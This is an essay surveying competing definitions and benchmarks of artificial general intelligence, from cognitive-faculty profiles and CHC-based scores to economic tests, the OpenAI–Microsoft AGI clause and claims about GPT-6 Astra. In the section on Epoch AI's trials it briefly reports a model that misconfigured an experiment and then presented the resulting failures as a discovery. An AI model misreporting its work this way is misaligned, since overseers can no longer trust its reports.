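Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) takes a step towards a task list by dividing human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting distraction). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

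Their procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system a wide range of private tasks that cover each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that falls behind people in even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory.

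A system that beats the median in all ten faculties is described as matching at least half of the sample. That is true in each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people beat the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but such a system would still be more evenly capable than a typical person.

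The comparison group also differs from the one in *Levels of AGI*. Shane Legg co-authored both papers and *From AGI to ASI*, and each uses a different group: adults with the relevant skill, adults who finished secondary school, and the median person. The same system could therefore pass by one of these standards and fail by another.

Burnell and colleagues did not publish scores for any real system, because several faculties still lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in an announcement also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps in testing.

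### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores real systems against that definition. To make the definition measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human mental ability into a few broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of test results by statistically analyzing which scores rise and fall together.

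The definition uses ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. Each ability's points are divided among several parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), understanding other people's beliefs (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). The test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, understanding other people's beliefs and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation.

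| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some tests of fluency |
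| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Most of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from reasoning, mathematics, hearing and vision. Long-term memory storage is the only broad ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, and it accounts for 10 of the 43 missing points. The tests for this ability include summarising the end of a story that the user showed the system yesterday and continuing to apply a correction without a reminder.

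In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues' published scores are for much older models than those now in use. Anyone can apply the definition to a newer model, because it is a list of tasks to check by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may then reach different totals.

It is unclear whether a model that keeps notes in files and searches them would earn the memory points. Such a model could describe yesterday's story, as the test requires. But Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of search tools a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a missing ability, and they say the same of feeding a model very long records of past work. Burnell and colleagues are closer to a purely functional definition, because they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how it remembers.

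### What the weights change

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points outside memory storage, or 63 per cent, so its total score would be 63 if memory storage were excluded. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, its total would be 44.

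The effect of equal weighting also depends on how abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. McGrew's list has a single entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories, but Hendrycks and colleagues count the two separately, which doubles the weight of long-term memory. With one entry for both, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent.

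They also leave out physical skills and senses such as touch and smell, because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight and divides the other half among four cognitive domains. A system that scored 80 per cent in each cognitive domain and 10 per cent in the sensorimotor one would score 45 per cent overall, or 66 per cent if all five domains had equal weight. The theory lists abilities but does not determine how much each should count in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore calls for researchers to disclose who adapted the tests, chose the weights and certified the result, even when the theory behind the tests is independent.

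However, because AGI requires a score of 100 per cent, a system must pass every task that has any weight. Different weights change how far a system appears to be from AGI, but a failing system still fails unless someone drops a task.

One objection to averaging scores across abilities is that the average can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent but has no long-term memory storage, so it forgets each day's work. It is not AGI by their definition, although a reader who saw only the total might think it nearly was. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

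Changing the formula would not solve this problem by itself. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. If GPT-5 earned one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise to 49 per cent, while its ordinary total would rise only from 57 to 58. Majumdar's alternative to the average gives 30 per cent, GPT-5's second-lowest score.

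The requirement of 100 per cent also sets a higher threshold than the phrase "well-educated adult" in the one-sentence definition suggests. The tests include calculus, art history, musical judgement and rapid use of a mouse, and many graduates would lose points somewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that a college degree is not enough.

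### The argument that AGI is already here

Four researchers reached the opposite verdict about existing models only a few months later. In a commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that by reasonable standards it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes much of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

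1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. People have it, and a pocket calculator does not.
2. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but we can recognise clear cases without one.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models have already provided more evidence of this kind than we ask of one another, including work comparable to that of human experts.

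Chen and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues partly because "almost all" allows gaps that a threshold of 100 per cent does not. Memory is the clearest example. David Duffy, who commented on the post, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs the formation of new memories, and thought that people with such a condition can still be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also write of "amnesia", but they think it disqualifies a system. Both views fit ordinary usage, since we would not call a patient with amnesia unintelligent but would not expect the patient to learn a new profession.

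The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the third step, arguing that intelligence cannot consist of behaviour alone because a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He added that when we judge a person, we know that a human brain produced the answers without help from a phone. Similarly, a shopper can judge fruit by a quick look, but not after learning that the shop stocks convincing fakes.

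A supporter of functional definitions can accept that the table is not intelligent in Maudlin's sense and still count it as AGI, as Legg and Hutter do, because it would do everything a person could do at a keyboard. Maudlin's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. Any test covers only a sample of tasks, and we assume that someone who does well on the sample can do the rest. That assumption is safer for people than for machines. Nearly everyone who can do calculus can also tell which of two notes is higher, but GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for musical judgement, which includes that task.

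Other commenters thought that Chen and colleagues had changed their definition partway through their argument. Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story replied that the definition in the first step is itself based on humans, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. Chen and colleagues could avoid this objection by restricting the list to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

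Will Conner raised a similar problem about agency. The commentary says that a system can be intelligent without forming its own goals, like an oracle that only answers questions. Conner thought it at least plausible that general intelligence requires setting new goals in unfamiliar situations, and wanted more argument. Under a functional definition, the answer depends on whether the task list includes tasks that require setting goals. For example, an oracle can answer questions about how to run a company, but someone else has to notice when to ask them.

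Chen and colleagues also reply to the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good a player as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but learning an unfamiliar game is also a cognitive task that people can do, and the slower learner would probably fail to master a new game in a year. Learning speed therefore matters even under a definition that counts only results, if the task list includes learning with a time limit.

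### Whether people are general at all

All of these proposals assume that people have general intelligence. In December 2025, Yann LeCun denied that they do, in a public dispute that began on social media. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had the resources. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

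In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors replied that they doubt brains have this power even in theory, but consider the question irrelevant. They argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They say he is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are bad at it.

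Hassabis and LeCun can both be right. Suppose someone tosses a coin to label each pattern on a panel of 60 lights "yes" or "no". There are about $10^{18}$ patterns, so reading the full list of labels at one per second would take about 36 billion years. A person with unlimited time and paper could learn the list, as Hassabis says, but no real person ever will, as LeCun says.

The same example weakens both arguments as claims about intelligence. A slow computer with a large enough disk could learn the list too. Nearly all possible problems are as patternless as these labels, so every finite system fails at nearly all of them. The fraction that people can solve is therefore a poor measure of how general they are across the problems anyone cares about.

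In response to the *Nature* commentary, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested that if intelligence means behaviour that suits the circumstances, speed is presumably part of it. Turing proved that one machine can imitate any other, but the imitation is usually much slower. On Easwaran's view, a machine that can compute everything slowly may be much less intelligent than the machines it imitates.

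### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system qualifies if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure this intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. Wang similarly identifies intelligence with the rate at which skill improves.

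They say that a good definition must describe something feasible, use the word "general" consistently and give researchers something to measure. They argue that existing definitions of AGI fail at least one of these tests. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it describes a human range of abilities as general. They call a summary of Levels of AGI infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform so well at so many tasks without adapting first. The second criticism is weak, because Levels of AGI asks a system to match the median skilled adult on most tasks within the human range, and it includes the ability to learn new skills.

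Limited resources are another reason to specialise. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each, and training a neural network on conflicting tasks can make it worse at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. But they accept that a system may contain specialised parts and send each task to the right one. Under a functional definition, such a system would be general if it worked, so their argument is as much about how to build a general system as it is against having one.

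Their own definition has the same problems they find in others. "Any task humans can do" covers at least as much as the task lists they call impossible to complete, and they don't say what makes a task useful. "Speed" is also ambiguous, because the definition doesn't specify whether it means elapsed time, compute or the amount of data needed. Suppose system X learns a task in 1 hour on 10,000 processors, while system Y takes 100 hours on 10 processors. X is a hundred times faster by the clock, but it uses 10,000 processor-hours and Y uses 1,000. If Y also needed only a tenth as many examples, it would use less data and compute than X but take longer.

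### Time, tools and training

A comparison with people always involves two resource budgets, one for the people and one for the system. Most of these definitions specify neither, although the choice can reverse the result. Suppose that a system and the median person in some comparison group take the same set of programming problems:

| Time allowed | Median person | System |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 60% |
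| 2 hours | 65% | 70% |
| 5 days | 90% | 75% |

The system scores above the human median with a time limit of ten minutes or two hours, but below it with a limit of five days. With a hundred times as much compute, it might exceed the median on the five-day version too. A threshold of "at least the 50th percentile" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the time limit and the compute budget.

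Hendrycks and colleagues count time mainly under Speed, which is worth 10 points. Their scores for GPT-5 come from a mode that chooses how long to think, and they note that it often answers slowly when it reasons at length. Faster hardware could add some of the missing Speed points without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. They still want researchers to measure it for every faculty, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is useless.

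Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, and suggest that the answer should depend on how people do the task in real life. A test of self-driving cars, for example, should compare them with drivers who have modern safety aids. Burnell and colleagues insist that the system and the people get the same tools. This is fair, but it can change what a test measures. A history quiz with Internet access tests searching rather than memory. They also point out that if the harness counts as part of the system, a better harness makes the same model more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

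The user's skill is another hidden resource. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that produced its best pictures.

None of the three main proposals limits how much training a system may have. A well-educated adult has had perhaps twenty years of experience, including sleep, while developers train large language models on trillions of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 11,000 years to read one trillion. Chen and colleagues regard this difference as irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent now, but Chollet thinks it determines how much intelligence the system's skill demonstrates.

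The system's costs also change from year to year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If a system matches a person's work on some task but needs $400 of compute where the person costs $25, then at that rate the two will cost the same after two years. The system's score on the task stays the same throughout, so it would get full credit from the start under a definition that counts only ability, but only after two years under one that limits it to the person's budget.

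## Economic definitions: doing most paid work

Economic definitions count a system as AGI if it can do the work that employers and customers pay people to do. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The task distribution comes from the labour market, and each task is weighted by what someone will pay for it. The definition is purely functional and sets no resource budget.

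### The charter's wording

OpenAI's term "highly autonomous" excludes a system that does good work only while a person steers it. OpenAI doesn't state how long a system must work alone or how much help it may have. Some help has to be acceptable, because a competent human designer also asks the client to clarify an unclear brief.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and the charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. A program that translates better than the median translator may still translate worse than the best one. One way to specify the comparison is to use percentiles of skilled adults, as Morris and colleagues do.

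Whether a machine can do "most" paid work depends on whether work is measured by jobs, pay or tasks. Suppose an economy has 90 cleaners who earn $30,000 each and 10 surgeons who earn $300,000 each. A machine that could replace only the surgeons would do 10 per cent of the jobs, but 53 per cent of the work as measured by pay. A machine that could do 90 per cent of the tasks in every job might not be able to do any job alone.

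As the charter is written, "work" includes physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can perform take up 34 per cent of working hours. If those tasks also account for three-quarters of the hours spent on physical tasks, physical tasks take up about 45 per cent of all working time. A system without a body would then have to outperform people at more than 90 per cent of the remaining work to reach half of all work. Weighting work by pay instead of hours would lower that requirement, because the workers most exposed to robots earn less than others.

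The work that counts as "economically valuable" changes over time. In 1800, about three-quarters of American workers worked on farms. Machines now do most of the ploughing, sowing and harvesting those workers did, but these machines aren't generally intelligent. By the standard of the 1800 economy, farm machinery would fall short of the charter's definition mainly because someone has to drive it, and self-driving tractors are removing that obstacle. The charter presumably refers to today's work, which is also changing.

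### A definition with money attached

Microsoft and OpenAI made the rights to OpenAI's technology depend on this definition. Their 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in the charter's words, except that it uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system". The contract therefore did specify what AGI was, contrary to Huxiu's claim, but its wording leaves all the choices above open.

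A later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 set a profit threshold for AGI, according to a report by the news site The Information quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's criterion rather than a replacement.

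The $100 billion figure came from the terms investors had agreed with OpenAI, not from an estimate of what a general intelligence could earn. If the investors had accepted half the maximum return, the same technology would have counted as AGI at $50 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. By then a declaration mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The announcement didn't explain what standard the experts would apply. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same.

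The trigger disappeared two months later. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause no longer applied. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer had any connection to the agreement. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The day before the announcement, Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he didn't restate the definition.

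### The employment test, and doing work more cheaply

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The AGI Society lists the employment test among proposed tests of general intelligence. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. "Acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform", since a program that keeps accounts as well as an ordinary bookkeeper passes for that job.

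Katja Grace and colleagues include cost in their definition, unlike Nilsson and OpenAI. In their regular surveys of AI researchers, they ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted the machines. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the equivalent date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

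"More cheaply" is a resource budget expressed in money. If a worker charges $w$ for a task and the machine costs $c$, the machine passes only if $c < w$. Market prices provide a way to convert time, memory and energy into one number, as Goertzel's efficiency formula requires.

Suppose a system does a $400 job better than the worker who usually does it, but uses $4,000 of computing. It may satisfy the charter because its work is better, but it fails the survey's definition. If prices then fall until the same computation costs $40, the system satisfies both, even though its abilities haven't changed.

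Wages can change the result as well. A worker abroad who charges $30 is cheaper than the machine at $40, so the machine passes in one country and fails in another. If workers at home lower their rate to $35 to keep the job, the machine fails there too. Whether a system passes under a budget set in money therefore depends on the labour market at a particular place and time.

The size of the employer also matters. Lashkari, Li and colleagues point out in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* that adapting AI to a task often has a fixed cost, such as fine-tuning a model. If the adaptation costs $50,000 and saves $2 each time the task is performed, a company benefits only if it performs the task more than 25,000 times. A large bakery chain might automate the inspection of its loaves, while a village baker with access to the same technology would lose money by doing so.

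The budget becomes easier for software to meet every year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Anthropic reports that robots, by contrast, are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and that at past rates of price decline this share would take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Robots would therefore get credit for much of the physical work in the economy under a definition that ignores cost, but for almost none under one that includes it.

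### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Researchers test the economic criterion by giving AI systems samples of paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare several such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, and OpenAI's GDPval:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 |
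| Origin | Past projects from the freelance platform Upwork | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them |
| Typical work | Design, animation, video, music | Research, writing, spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Success | Judges find the result at least as good as the freelancer's | Judges prefer the result to the expert's, or call it a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

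The best scores come from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Both predate the GPT-6 models, so the scores show what was possible in February rather than now.

One project in the Remote Labor Index asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards that the system has to look up.

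Some of the difference in scores comes from the harness. Freelancers use programs such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some of the AI systems had to use. The first round also limited the systems to one hour per project. The testers later extended the limit and installed more software, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 4 per cent. Language models were also weaker at visual work than at text.

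GDPval's 74 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro combines wins over the human expert in 60 per cent of comparisons with ties in 14 per cent. GPT-5.2 at extra-high reasoning effort won 50 per cent and tied 21 per cent, so it succeeded in 71 per cent of comparisons if matching the experts is enough, but only 50 per cent if "outperform" requires a win.

Even a perfect score on either test would not show that a system can do most paid work. Each task comes as a single brief with the necessary information, and the system never discusses the work with the client. Real jobs involve unclear goals, interruptions and knowledge of how a company operates. APEX-Agents, another test that Brand and Burnham review, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects to tasks in banking, consulting and law. The best system scored 30 per cent, although experts needed only two hours per task on average. The designers also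 chose tasks for their difficulty, so the added files and projects were not the only reason for the low score.

Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean workers delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do. Epoch AI considered GDPval the benchmark most likely to give early warning of job automation, but concluded that it had the same problem as most others, because models overtook its human baseline soon after its release.

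The choice of tasks is also open to dispute. OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and gave each occupation 30 tasks, regardless of how many people work in it. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, so their benchmark covers those and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent on it. Their selection makes sense for tracking where AI will earn money, but the charter's "most economically valuable work" includes the industries they omit.

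### Task length and reliability

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures something close to autonomy: how long a task can be before a system is more likely to fail than succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from that time. The curve has the form

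$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours means that the system has an even chance on tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The system itself may finish or fail within minutes.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon drastically. Huxiu reports that the horizon for GPT-6 drops from 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability to 70 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures may belong to Opus 4.6, for which METR's corrected estimate was also 12 hours, but the tenfold drop is informative whichever model it describes. The two points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On the same curve, the horizon would be 18 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and 5 minutes at 95 per cent, though this extrapolates beyond the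 reported figures.

Estimates of long horizons also rest on few tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, which increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The reliability a job requires depends partly on what failure costs. Suppose an attempt by a machine costs $40, a person can check the result for $60, and a worker redoes failed jobs for $400. If the machine succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost is

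$$40 + 60 + 400(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 50 per cent, the average cost is $300, so the employer saves a quarter of the usual cost even though the machine fails half the time. The employer breaks even at 25 per cent. At 4 per cent, the average rises to $484, which is more than the usual cost. A system can therefore be commercially valuable while a person still checks every result, long before it is "highly autonomous". The machine has to be far more reliable where checking takes as long as doing the job, or where one missed error could kill someone.

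### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tried to make its test more like employment by using its own staff's work. In October, the researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

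The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two reasons why this doesn't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the work: the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

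In November, Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the contractor standard in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

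This is strong evidence that current models cannot replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. The sample is small and comes from one research organisation. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the result of zero leaves out at least one task that a model could usually do. Allowing only a single attempt is also harsher than ordinary employment, where a manager comments on a draft and the employee revises it.

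### Profits, adoption and falling prices

A profit threshold for AGI can produce both false positives and false negatives. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, but its products were not AGI. Suppose instead that two companies own identical systems that can do almost any job. One has a monopoly and earns $100 billion. The other earns little, because ten competitors drive prices down or because its country bans the system, so only the first meets the threshold. The reported agreement counted what a system is *able* to earn, which avoids waiting for the money to arrive but still requires assumptions about competitors, prices and laws.

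Employment figures are an equally indirect measure, because companies may take years to adopt a technology that already works. Lashkari and colleagues model automation by computer vision and project that by 2035 it will reach 23 per cent of firms, which employ 60 per cent of workers. Anthropic lists customers' preferences and regulation among the obstacles for robots. Grace and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about feasibility. But slow adoption can also mean that a system is less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. Hong and colleagues offer this explanation for AI's limited economic impact so far, since work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes.

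Automation also changes the weights in the definition. Suppose an economy has three kinds of work, for which customers pay $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion a year. A system that outperforms people at the first kind does 60 per cent of the work by value, so it meets the "most" threshold. Competition between suppliers of the system then cuts the price of that work by nine-tenths, to $6 billion. The system's share falls to 13 per cent of a $46 billion total, so it no longer qualifies, although it can do everything it could do before. Anthropic's historical figures suggest that something like this happens in practice, because wages over the past 50 years fell more in jobs exposed to robots than in others.

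Fixing the weights at a date before the automation, for example at 2018 prices, would prevent this reversal. But the list of jobs would gradually go out of date, and a system could eventually pass by mastering jobs that hardly anyone still does. Statisticians who measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods have a similar problem, and they deal with it by updating the basket regularly. A definition of AGI could do the same, as long as anyone who claims that a system has passed states which year's economy they used.

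### One system or many

A large collection of narrow programs might also meet the charter's definition, even if none of them could learn a new job. One could prepare tax returns, another translate contracts and a third weld car bodies, with enough others that together they outperformed people at most paid work. The charter's plural, "systems", seems to allow such a collection, while the singular in the Microsoft contract seems to exclude it.

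Requiring a single system doesn't exclude a collection of separate programs, because a developer could put them all behind one interface that sends each task to the right program. Nilsson's proposal suggests a better requirement, that people could teach the system to do any of thousands of jobs. He wanted researchers to pass the employment test with general-purpose systems of this kind rather than with a separate program for each job.

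An employer could test whether a system is general by giving it a job that did not exist when its developers finished it, along with the training a new employee would receive. A fixed collection of narrow programs would fail unless one of them happened to suit the job. If people had to write the missing program, they would be doing valuable work that the collection could not do. A collection that could write and test the program itself would have learned the job, so there would be little reason to call it narrow.

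## GPT-6 Astra judged by each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It can write software, answer scientific questions and operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors in its largest training run so far. Within three days of the release, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had both said AGI was here.

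### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

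Brockman explained this view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but people turned out to have their own definitions. Brockman thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This prediction is about opinion, so a survey could test it, but it doesn't specify what a system has to be able to do.

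OpenAI already had two definitions of AGI. Its charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and elsewhere the company describes AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the second definition does not specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. Brockman did not measure Astra against either definition. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but suggested that it was "sort of" here.

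On 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the Nvidia systems that trained Astra and to the next Nvidia processors about to come online. In 2024, Huang had said AGI could come within five years if it meant passing almost every exam designed for people. In March 2026, six months before Astra's release, he said AGI had already been achieved, so Astra cannot have been the evidence for that claim.

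Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, which quotes this reply, judges in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra meets the first of four stages of AGI that the firm described in August 2025. This stage requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. But Forrester's general definition of AGI is software that pursues goals autonomously across domains, so a system can reach the first stage without meeting the definition.

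### What Astra did, and what another model did

On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Turing. It found evidence on several, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. The comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. It also lists long-standing benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, which OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not cover.

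Apart from Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reported results such as these:

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | Not given |
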